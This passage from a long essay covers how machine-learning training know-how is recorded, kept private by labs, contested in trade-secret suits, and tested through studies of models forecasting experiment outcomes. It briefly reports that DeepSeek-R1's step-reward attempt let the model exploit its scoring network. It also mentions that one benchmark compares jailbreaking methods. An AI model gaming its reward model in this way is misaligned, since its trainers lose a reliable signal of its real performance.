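Other researchers have tried to write down the craft of training in general, rather than record a particular run. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, wrote *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) because a broken network often still trains, just a little worse. He recommends adding one piece at a time and predicting what should happen before looking. A classifier with ten categories should begin with a loss of about 2.30, the negative natural logarithm of one in ten. If it starts at 5, the starting weights or the loss calculation are probably wrong. Next he trains on a handful of examples until the network has memorised them. A network that cannot do this almost certainly has a bug, and there is no point in giving it more data.

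Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google, cover the later stage in *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*. Their main concern is how to compare settings fairly. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether 12 layers are better than 4. If she uses the learning rate that suits 4 layers for both, the deeper network may lose only because it needed a lower one. The procedure is roughly this:

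1. Choose one question and the setting it is about, here the number of layers.
2. Decide which other settings must be tuned again for each answer. The learning rate is one, since the best value depends on the depth. Keep the rest fixed, and accept that the result may hold only for those fixed values.
3. Pick a range of learning rates, spread the trials evenly over it, and give each depth the same number of trials.
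4. Check where the best trials fall. If the best learning rate for 12 layers is at the edge of the range, widen the range and run more.
5. Compare the best trial at each depth, and look at its training curves for signs of trouble.
6. Repeat the winner with different random seeds before adopting it, in case the difference is noise.

Experienced researchers do much of this without thinking about it, and many published comparisons skip step 2. Someone who follows the list mechanically will avoid the most common unfair comparison, but she must still choose the question and guess which settings interact with it. Following the list also takes dozens of trials. The OPT team could not run that many, so it stayed as close as possible to settings that others had published.

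### Experiments that failed

Most of what a research team tries does not work, and the team publishes very few of these failures. Part of the reason is that a bad idea can produce the same poor results as a bug or a badly chosen setting. To convince reviewers that the idea is at fault, researchers have to rule out the other explanations, which can take more work than reporting a success. They get little credit for it, and a company may be happy to let its competitors repeat the mistake.

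This skews what a language model reads. Suppose 20 groups try a trick that has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an apparent improvement by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one group sees an improvement, and that group is the most likely to write a paper. The model then reads about one success and no failures. From the accurate observation that papers about the trick report gains, it would wrongly conclude that the trick works. Some researchers are now testing whether records of past outcomes improve a model's forecasts.

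Some researchers do publish their failures. Since 2020, workshops such as *Insights from Negative Results in NLP* and *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* have asked for papers about them. One of the most widely read examples is the section on unsuccessful attempts in the paper for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The team tried rewarding the model for each correct step instead of only for the final answer. They found that steps were hard to define and hard to label as right or wrong at scale, and that the model could too easily exploit the network that did the scoring. They also tried searching through possible partial answers, as game-playing programs search through moves, but there were far too many possibilities and they could not train a reliable network to guide the search.

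DeepSeek's section on its failed approaches probably saved other teams a good deal of time. But it gives no scores or settings, and DeepSeek adds that the failures do not mean these approaches can't work. Readers can't tell whether the team spent a week or six months on them, which would affect how much weight the failures deserve. The logs are more detailed, and for the OPT team's failed switch away from AdamW they include a date, a run and a curve.

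### What is still missing from the logs

These teams managed to write down nearly everything they tried to. They wrote software to recover from hardware faults, and a few lines were enough to describe the signs of a numerical failure. A model can also use written know-how without any new training. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) describes a package of instructions that an agent reads before it starts a training job, including which GPU suits which size of model.

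Judging a loss curve by eye is the main exception. Even there, the problem may be that experts have less shared knowledge than the word "instinct" suggests, not that they can't express it. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a chapter in an online engineering handbook, shows a gallery of curves, compares them to heartbeats, and warns that its explanations are more often than not "educated guesses". The people who advised the Marin team had seen plenty of curves and still disagreed about whether the run was doomed.

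The logs do have a systematic gap, though. Engineers write an entry when they do something, but much of the skill of watching a run is knowing when to leave it alone. An engineer who sees a spike and decides it is harmless may not record that decision, and published curves show only the spike. A team could fix this by asking whoever is on call to note what they ignored and why, which would take a minute each time.

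The other limitation is quantity. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists all the public logbooks its compilers knew of, with six entries for 2021 to 2023. Marin has added a lot since, but the public logs are still tiny compared with the text of published papers. The companies that train the largest models have presumably accumulated far more in private.

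## Know-how that stays inside frontier laboratories

Outsiders cannot read the code, logs and messages of the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. They have to judge how much unpublished knowledge these companies hold from indirect evidence: what the companies leave out of their reports, what they sue over, what their staff say, and how soon other developers catch up.

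### What the reports stopped saying

Meta's team could aim for 175 billion weights because OpenAI had published the size of GPT-3. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor how it had trained it. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained that the 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the training data. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI withheld the details mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He expected safety to become a reason too, once models could easily do harm.

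OpenAI was similarly vague about GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* mentions "diverse datasets" and new techniques for training larger models on data derived from smaller ones, but does not explain how those techniques work. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news item on the release, calls the techniques "unspecified".

Sutskever's explanation implies that OpenAI thought the missing details would save its rivals time. This is some evidence that the details were valuable, but he did not estimate how much time they would save. A company can also withhold details for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits over copyrighted text in its training data. If a report omits the training method, readers cannot tell from it whether the method is ingenious or ordinary.

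### What OpenAI's staff said about GPT-4.5

In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded conversation between Sam Altman, its chief executive, and three of the people behind GPT-4.5. Okemwa reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* that one of them, Alex Paino, said retraining GPT-4 would now probably take only five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people. Paino pointed out that the company had already trained GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's standard, with a much smaller team by reusing much of the GPT-4.5 research.

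Paino's estimate suggests that OpenAI had moved much of its know-how into code, tools and settings, because a team of ten could not do the job if most of that know-how were still in the heads of hundreds of people. Know-how in that form would be private, but of a kind that a model could learn. However, Paino was guessing in conversation, and nobody has tested his guess. His ten people would also be OpenAI employees with OpenAI's software and computers, so the estimate is weak evidence of what ten outsiders could do.

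Daniel Selsam, another of the three, gave a different explanation. "Just finding out someone else did something — it becomes immensely easier," he said, and he called this knowledge "a huge cheat code". The physicist who told Collins about the helium-neon laser had made the same point. If Selsam is right, a company that releases a product reveals one of its most useful facts, that the product is possible, even if it keeps the details secret. But OpenAI's staff knew both that GPT-4 was possible and exactly how they had built it, so his remark does not separate the effects of the two kinds of knowledge.

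The conversation also covered a rare bug that caused silent errors during the GPT-4.5 run. The bug was in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in the public PyTorch library, and it took the engineers a great deal of work to find, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), an unsigned summary of the recording, adds that the staff voted on the most likely cause and that the explanation with the least support turned out to be right. The summary is a weak source because it is unsigned, but if the story is accurate, some of the most experienced engineers in the field could not identify the fault by instinct.

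### Hiring and lawsuits

Employees who leave a company also take private know-how with them, including their memory of what worked and what didn't. OpenAI has grown from about 1,000 to over 4,000 employees since it launched ChatGPT, and nearly half of its recent hires came from large technology companies such as Google, Meta and Apple, according to a summary of Business Insider's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*.

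Some companies have gone to court over this. The most relevant cases concern Xuechen Li, who joined Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked on its chatbot, Grok. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, xAI alleges that he copied confidential files to his own storage on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. In the same week he sold about $7 million of xAI stock in two sales, the second of which xAI had helped arrange because it valued his work and wanted to keep him. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI also claims he admitted the theft in writing.

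In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), federal judge Rita Lin told Li to return xAI's confidential information and hand over his devices and accounts so that examiners could find and delete the rest. The temporary order also prohibited him from using or disclosing that information, and barred him from working on generative AI for any competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion. After that, it would not have stopped him from taking his general skill to a rival. OpenAI says that Li never worked there.

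xAI then sued OpenAI itself, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. It accused two of them of taking source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. As Brittain (2026), in *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*, reports, she found no allegation that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal secrets, or that the former employees had used any after they arrived.

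xAI's revised complaint came down to a single event, a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, a legal commentary, xAI alleged that he had disclosed its techniques for reinforcement learning and post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, for Grok 4. xAI argued that OpenAI had been "lagging" in these areas, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* recounts. Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June 2026, and did not allow another. She wrote that asking candidates about their past work is a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She also held that a company which merely receives a secret that a candidate volunteers has not misappropriated it. In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked the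 court to award it more than $1 million in legal costs, as Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, reports.

xAI's case thus moved from files to things an engineer might say in an interview, and it became harder to win. Mondaq cites a California ruling that employees may use their own knowledge for a new employer, because forbidding it would amount to a ban on working for competitors, which the state does not allow. So courts protect a company's files much better than its employees' skills. The files are also the part of the know-how that a language model could learn most directly.

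In a similar dispute in April 2026, a judge in California ordered a data-labelling firm not to use information allegedly obtained by interviewing and hiring a competitor's employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). Apple sued OpenAI in July, alleging among other things that job candidates were told to bring in parts of Apple products. That case is about hardware, so it has little bearing on machine learning.

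None of these cases shows what the know-how is worth. A company that claims theft has an incentive to exaggerate the value of its files, and Lin dismissed xAI's suit without having to decide how valuable xAI's were. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, it may be impossible to tell whether a piece of stolen code contributed to a particular ability of a rival's model, at least without deep access to the rival's systems and development history.

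### How far open-weight models trail

Another approach is to measure how quickly other developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. It estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months up to October 2025, and by about four months since January 2026.

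Private know-how is only one possible cause of the closed laboratories' lead of about four months. Computing power also affects it. Suppose two teams have the same know-how, but one has half as much computing power, and the amount that a leading model needs doubles every eight months. The team with less computing power will then be eight months behind. A difference in computing power alone could therefore produce a four-month gap.

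Other effects make the gap look too small. Developers of open-weight models can train on a closed model's answers to large numbers of questions. Their model then acquires some of the closed model's abilities, but the developers do not learn how the other laboratory produced them, just as a physicist could buy a working laser without learning to build one. Closed laboratories may also use their best models internally for a while before releasing them, and a comparison of released models leaves out that period. Hiring also narrows the gap, but it does so by spreading the know-how itself.

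A more basic problem is that open-weight developers do not necessarily share what they know. A company can release its weights but keep its data, training code and logs private, so the gap partly reflects differences between one company's private know-how and another's. Marin and Hugging Face publish much more, so comparing their models with frontier models would come closer to measuring what public text lacks. But their models are far smaller, and the difference in computing power would outweigh everything else.

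The estimates support the more limited conclusion that well-funded rivals can match a leading laboratory's released model within a few months, whether by rediscovering its methods, hiring its staff or copying its outputs. Any one company is therefore unlikely to have a secret that keeps it far ahead for long. But several companies may each have a great deal of unpublished know-how.

### Training on a company's own records

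A company could fine-tune a model on its code, logs and messages directly, and could also turn these records into exercises. For example, it could give the model a project's notes up to a certain date, ask it to choose the next experiment or predict the result of a planned one, and compare the answer with what happened. Because the records include abandoned runs, the exercises would cover failures as well as successes.

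A model trained on private messages might repeat them to customers, so the company would probably have to use it only internally. Some of the advice in them would also be out of date, such as the OPT team's methods for dealing with 16-bit overflow.

More ambitiously, a laboratory's records could be used to teach a model judgement. To choose experiments better than the laboratory's researchers do, a model would have to see the results of many more experiments, learn more from each one, or make up for weaker judgement by reasoning for much longer. New experiments are expensive, but a laboratory has already run thousands. Its logs, perhaps supplemented by interviews with its researchers, might give a model enough experience to develop research taste.

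The main objection is that the researchers would still have more experience than a model trained on their logs. Much of that experience is tacit and was never written down, and each researcher remembers a different part of it. A log may record that someone stopped a run on its third day but not the suspicion that made her stop it. The proposal therefore depends on how well a model can work out people's reasons from their decisions.

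### Extracting experts' unstated rules

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used an existing set of real online conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each conversation stops at a mistake by the child and is paired with two replies, the one a novice tutor gave and the one an expert teacher would have given. The researchers who collected the conversations had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide.

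Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to write down how the experts think. For comparison, they also had it write one guide without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations but limited to three steps. GPT-4o then followed each guide when replying to mistakes in 122 new conversations. The researchers also gave each guide to people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, who wrote their own replies. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each guide raised GPT-4o's score, and how far the novices' replies remained below the experts'.

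| Guide | Gain in GPT-4o's score | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| From GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| From 320 conversations, limited to three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| From 320 conversations, any form | 0.716 | −0.088 |

The guide that GPT-4o drew freely from the conversations did best in both tests. It beat the experts' own explanation by 0.246 points when GPT-4o used it, and by 0.517 points when novices did. The negative number in the last row means that the novices scored slightly above the experts, but the difference is well within the margin of error. When the guide was based on only one to three conversations, GPT-4o's replies scored at or below the experts' level, and they became consistently better once it had seen enough conversations.

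The second row shows that GPT-4o, given no conversations, wrote a guide about as good as the one from the interviews. It had finished its training before the interview study came out, so it must have drawn on other public text. In this case, what the experts could say about their skill added little to what the model already had, and their recorded decisions added more.

The conversations improved GPT-4o's score by only 0.284 points on a ten-point scale, compared with using the guide it wrote without them. The reported differences also imply that the expert teachers' replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's replies with no guide. Either GPT-4o was already as good as the experts or, more likely, the scoring missed much of what made them experts.

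The gains came mostly from tone. Part of the score was for how caring a reply sounded, and the guide from the conversations clearly beat the guide from the interviews on this. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either test. The guide from the conversations told novices to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of those who used it opened with something like "Good try". The guide from the interviews mentioned encouragement only as one option in a long list. GPT-4o had therefore found a real habit that the experts had not emphasised, though many teaching manuals would mention it.

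Cho and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-4o general tips from two university web pages on correcting students. Overall, the tips did about as well as the guide from the conversations, but they scored 0.4 and 0.6 points lower on usefulness. This suggests that the conversations did contain some knowledge specific to mathematics teaching.

To check the scoring, eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies. Their overall ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their ratings of usefulness agreed less well (0.54). The main results held when another company's model did the scoring and when two newer Claude models did the whole task. The method failed with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from 2024, whose guides did no better than having no guide.

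A laboratory could copy this design by giving a model its past decisions about which experiments to run and asking it to write down the rules behind them. Research would be a harder test than tutoring. A tutor's reply responds to four lines of conversation, all of which the model can read, but a researcher's decision to drop a project may depend on weeks of work and a remark over lunch. The tutoring data also paired an expert's reply with a novice's reply to the same mistake, so the model could compare them, while a laboratory's logs rarely contain two decisions about the same situation.

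### Asking the people who know

Different people know different things, and records alone do not solve that problem. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that asks them. The agent had to describe a company's data table, starting with only the names of the table and its columns. It began by questioning junior employees. After each answer, it updated its description, scored it out of ten and listed what was missing. If someone mentioned a colleague who might know more, it went to that person next.

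In 864 simulations, the agent had a 94.9% success rate in recovering the full description, and it could do so without talking to the one employee who had known everything at the start. But the company was fictional, and its employees were also language models. Zuin and colleagues modelled each column as a separate fact that spread through the staff like an infection, so all the knowledge could be put into words. The simulated employees also had no reason to withhold anything, unlike the scientists in Collins's laser study. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can assemble scattered facts, but hardly any evidence that it can extract a skill.

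### What the laboratories have said

OpenAI's statements about GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o show that the company reuses its own work, but not whether its models have trained on its engineers' logs and messages. Laboratories also publish figures on how much of their research their models do, but a model could do that work by reading internal files during a task, without having trained on them. Outsiders therefore don't know how many companies train models on such records, or whether this training helps with judgement as well as routine code.

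A California law may eventually force some disclosure about training data. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), the law requires developers to publish documentation of the data used to train generative AI systems, and xAI failed to get an injunction against it. But it applies to systems that are "publicly available to Californians for use", so a company that trained a model on its private records and kept it for its own researchers would apparently not have to publish anything about those records.

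## Predicting which machine-learning ideas will work

Experienced researchers often say they can tell whether an experiment will work before anyone runs it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a skill that even experts acquire only through long experience. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) calls it an "esoteric intuition" about how a change to a network or its settings will affect training.

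An instinct for which ideas will work is easier to test than most tacit knowledge because the person who has it doesn't need to explain it. A researcher predicts which idea will work, somebody runs the experiment, and the result shows whether she was right. The same test works for a language model. If a model that has run no experiments predicts their results well, it must have picked up the skill from what people wrote. The main danger is that the model has already read the results, so a fair test needs experiments whose results were made public after its training data ended, or never made public.

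Good forecasts would also save money by helping groups choose which ideas to test. An agent can propose hundreds of ideas in an afternoon, but few groups can afford to test more than a handful.

### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs of ideas

Wen and colleagues took their ideas from conference papers. They had a language model find pairs of methods compared in the same paper, summarise each method without its results, and record which one won on more of the paper's benchmarks. For example, a pair might describe two ways of jailbreaking a model (tricking it into ignoring its safety rules). The forecaster reads both summaries and predicts which method won. Students checked the test pairs against the papers and corrected errors. Each test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data for GPT-4.1, the team's main model, ended.

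Models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, even though it could search older papers, and o3, a reasoning model, did about the same. Tossing a coin for every answer would score only 25%, since both answers must be right, so Wen and colleagues are a little harsh in calling these results no better than random guessing. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs, it would have been right on 65% of the others, so its inconsistency may have hidden some skill.

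Fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs raised GPT-4.1's score to 77%, but it raised GPT-3.5's only from 45.0% to 53.7%. GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021, and Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more partly because its training data covered later research. If so, fine-tuning mostly taught GPT-4.1 to use what it had learned in pretraining.

Wen and colleagues got these gains by training on outcomes alone. When they also trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to the right answer, it scored 48.0%. The best version of the system therefore picks winning ideas without giving reasons, much like Polanyi's witness recognising a face. They think the reasoning was too poor to learn from, so a stronger model's reasoning might have helped.

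For comparison with the system, 25 researchers in language processing, who had published 18.6 papers on average, judged 45 pairs across five topics. Five researchers judged the pairs in each topic and spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researchers in each topic, chosen with hindsight, were right on 27 in total (60.0%). The system's two-pair lead over them is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 45, but its seven-pair lead over the majority vote is more convincing.

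The experts also barely shared an instinct about the ideas, let alone a correct one. Each expert's answer matched the majority of the group 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between conference reviewers. But five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, since each of them is part of it. However, the experts had only summaries of other people's projects, whereas a researcher usually makes such forecasts about her own project, whose code and earlier results she knows.

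A model could also score well on published pairs through a shortcut, by working out which summary describes the new method, because papers usually propose one of the methods they compare and that method usually wins. Wen and colleagues found that the system did about as well when the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as preferring mathematical ideas, and kept the 289 they could test. On average the system scored 81.3% when a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it pointed to the wrong one. It somewhat favoured complicated and specialised ideas, but could still do the task when that preference was misleading.

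The most demanding test used 33 ideas that had never appeared online. Researchers in an earlier study had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The system predicted whether each idea had beaten its baseline and was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

### The same task with much smaller models

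Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (May 2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, showed that the task doesn't need a large model. They built 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that collected leaderboards of published results, and fine-tuned models with 8 billion weights. They used the same strict scoring, under which random guessing would get 25%. Fine-tuning raised the best small model's score from about 25% to 77.1%, while GPT-5, which they did not fine-tune, scored 61.1%.

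Mule and colleagues also tried their models on Wen and colleagues' test pairs without further training, and the best one scored 67.5%. They compare this with GPT-4.1's score before fine-tuning, but the fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned version, which scored 77%. Even that comparison is approximate, because the 2025 paper gives 1,585 test pairs and the copy that Mule and colleagues received had 1,750.

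Their own test is easier to pass without insight into research. They took the test ideas from the same years as the training ideas, so the models were not forecasting the future, and the leaderboards had been public for years. Entries on a leaderboard also come from different papers, so one may beat another because it used a larger network. On the pairs with the widest gaps, most of the trained models favoured newer ideas, which are often better. One model that had to explain its choices would describe an idea as "more recent", although the summaries contained no dates. On leaderboards outside language processing, the best small model scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, so much of what the small models had learned was probably specific to one field.

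### Forecasting how much an idea will change a score

A choice between two ideas doesn't show how much better one is. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models for a number instead. They used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictor for a dataset, including ones on predicting New York taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. They started each from a working program that scored near the middle of the leaderboard.

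Three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3) each proposed four changes to every program, then two further changes to each of the four new programs. That made 12 ideas per model and task, and 288 in all. The model that proposed an idea also implemented it and trained the result. In one case, Fable 5.1 suggested adding a second predictor and averaging its answers with those of the first, which cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361. To get failures as well as successes, the researchers asked for half of the ideas to look reasonable but make the score worse. Excluding failed runs and unusable answers left 269 ideas to analyse.

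The three models that had proposed the ideas, plus Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, then forecast the score after each change. Bansal and colleagues gave each model the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact code edit. They divided each score change by the standard deviation of the score changes on that task, to make results comparable across tasks as different as taxi fares and dog breeds.

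Their main measure is R², which indicates how closely the forecasts and the real changes follow a straight line. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if every point lies on the line. If three ideas change the score by −2, 0 and +2, and a model forecasts −1, 0 and +1, its R² is 1 because the forecasts are in the right order and proportionally spaced, even though each is half the right size. The slope of the line, here 0.5, measures size separately.

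| Model | R² | Slope | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

The models were better at predicting whether an idea would help than by how much. Their accuracy on direction rose further when the researchers left out changes too small to distinguish from noise. Results varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and only 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another.

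### What an R² of 0.49 is worth

An agent with many ideas mainly needs to pick a good one. R² is the square of the correlation between forecasts and results, so an R² of 0.49 means a correlation of 0.7. Bansal and colleagues assume that forecasts and results both follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, an idea's real gain is on average 0.7 times as many standard deviations above the mean as its forecast. The idea the model ranks highest therefore gives, on average, 0.7 of the gain of the best idea.

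Suppose an agent has ten ideas whose gains average zero with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the ten will gain about 1.5 points, and the one that Opus 5.5 ranks highest will gain about 1.1. Kimi K3, with a correlation of 0.36, would pick an idea that gains about 0.6, and a random pick would gain zero.

These gains are relative to the average idea, which matters if most ideas lower the score. If the average idea in the example lowers it by a point, the best one raises it by only 0.5 and the one Opus 5.5 rates highest raises it by about 0.1. The agent avoids a loss but makes almost no progress. The bell curve is also an approximation, since most of the 269 ideas changed the score very little and a few changed it a lot.

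Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimates large changes, because every slope is below 1. When an idea raised the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically forecast about 1.2. This doesn't show that the models are too cautious. The ideas that do best usually had some luck that nobody could have foreseen, so even an ideal forecaster would underestimate them. A more useful measure is the average real gain for each standard deviation of forecast gain, which is R² divided by the slope. For Opus 5.5 that is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8 standard deviations. By this measure its forecasts were slightly too bold, and so were those of the other four models.

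Individual forecasts suggest that the models use several kinds of knowledge. In a task about predicting which online requests for a free pizza succeed, Opus 5.5 forecast that adding a column with the giver's name would raise the score by 2.96 standard deviations, and the real gain was 2.75. This probably took no feel for training, only the realisation that a request with a known giver has succeeded. In a task about dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed making one setting ten times stronger as a change that would hurt. Opus 5.5 forecast a loss of 1.29, but the score rose by 1.00, which is the sort of surprise researchers mean when they say that one has to try things.

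Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 both implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, so the outcome depended mostly on the idea and not on which model wrote the code. No model favoured its own proposals. More reasoning helped the three strongest models, and raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49.

The study has three main weaknesses. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so nobody knows how high a perfect forecaster could score. Asking for harmful ideas probably made the task easier than it would be in practice, where an agent trying to improve a program has to choose among ideas that all look promising. The competitions are old and public, so the models have probably read discussions of what worked in them. The forecasts may therefore show how much know-how public text contains about a popular kind of problem,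 and would probably be worse for a new one.

*ArchitectureIQ* reports similar results. It tested whether language models and human researchers could predict which of several training setups would work best on a dataset, where guessing would give 33.3%. Frontier models scored about 76%, while the best of ten human researchers scored 66% on a subset of 50 questions. But on questions that were only about the network's design, GPT-6 Astra scored 38% and the best human 65%. Perhaps models do better on settings such as the learning rate because public code contains many examples of them. The paper also compresses the models' intuition into a short knowledge base that people can read, which suggests that much of this intuition had not been written down but could be.

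### Giving the model records of past experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested models without showing them any results from the project. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could read such results. The team, based mainly at Amazon, ran 2,653 experiments in nine research projects, from pretraining small language models to making a finished model run faster. The experiments used about 172,000 hours of GPU time. The record of each experiment describes the project, the change and the measured gain.

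Claude Opus 5 then forecast the gains from changes that were not in its records, once with no records and once with records from the same project in its prompt. Its weights stayed frozen. Wang and colleagues scored the forecasts by rank correlation, on which a random order would average 0. They also tried a simple statistical method that finds the most similar past experiments and averages their results.

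| Project | Opus 5 without records | Similar experiments only | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small model | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics training | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Faster inference | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Records improved the forecasts in all five projects, from an average of 0.51 to 0.77. The simple method beat Opus 5 without records in four of the five, so part of the improvement needs no language model, only a list of past results. The combination did best in all five. When the researchers had to pick three of 16 candidate changes to run, using the records reduced the gain they lost from missing the best change by 58% on average.

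Records from other projects also helped, though less. Across five pretraining projects, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when Opus 5 saw records only from the other four. The simple method's correlation fell to 0.36, and an example from the Nanochat project shows why. Variants of Muon, an alternative to the Adam optimiser, had mostly helped in the other projects, so the simple method forecast a gain of 0.018 for one of them. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had forecast a loss of 0.035 without any records. Past results are useful only to a forecaster who understands how the new project differs from the old ones, and here Opus 5 had that understanding from its own pretraining.

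Wang and colleagues repeated the test on the first project in the table with 13 language models. The correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest one without. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correlation by only 0.04, while giving it the records at the lowest setting increased it by 0.28.

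Much of what looks like instinct about a project may therefore be memory of its earlier results, which a team can write down and a frozen model can read. Private know-how also looks more valuable, because an older model that has read a laboratory's records, including the failures that teams rarely publish, could forecast that laboratory's experiments better than the newest model without those records. Wang and colleagues warn that better forecasting could favour organisations with large archives.

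The evidence does not yet extend to frontier training. The pretraining projects used models with under 200 million weights, and the comparison of 13 models comes from only one of those projects. The team also produced the records itself in a uniform format, while a real laboratory's history is scattered across code, messages and half-finished notes. The records leave out the researchers' reasons for trying each change, so the study doesn't test whether a model can recover those reasons.

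### Agents ranking their own experiments

Research taste includes thinking of experiments and deciding which are worth running, as well as forecasting their results. Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, tested these skills in six models using seven language-processing papers, chosen from August and September 2026 so that little follow-up work existed. Each model read a paper and proposed five small experiments inspired by it. For each experiment, it set a threshold in advance, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points, and gave the probability that the result would meet it. It also ranked the five from most to least worth doing. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of agents.

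A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three models judged the results. They rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The judges most valued the original agent's top-ranked experiment in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment that the original agent had written first worked about as well. The ranking did better by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), so Kanke could not show that the ranking helped.

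One reason is that the agents mostly ranked their experiments in the order they had written them. Their top choice was the one they wrote first in 47% of cases, and they tended to write the most obvious experiments first. The first experiment was still better than a random one, which suggests the agents had some judgement. They may have used it in deciding what to write first, and so had little to add when asked for a ranking.

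Kanke scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the pass rate of the experiments on the other six papers. Studying the code and searching the literature didn't seem to help, though, since a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals did about as well.

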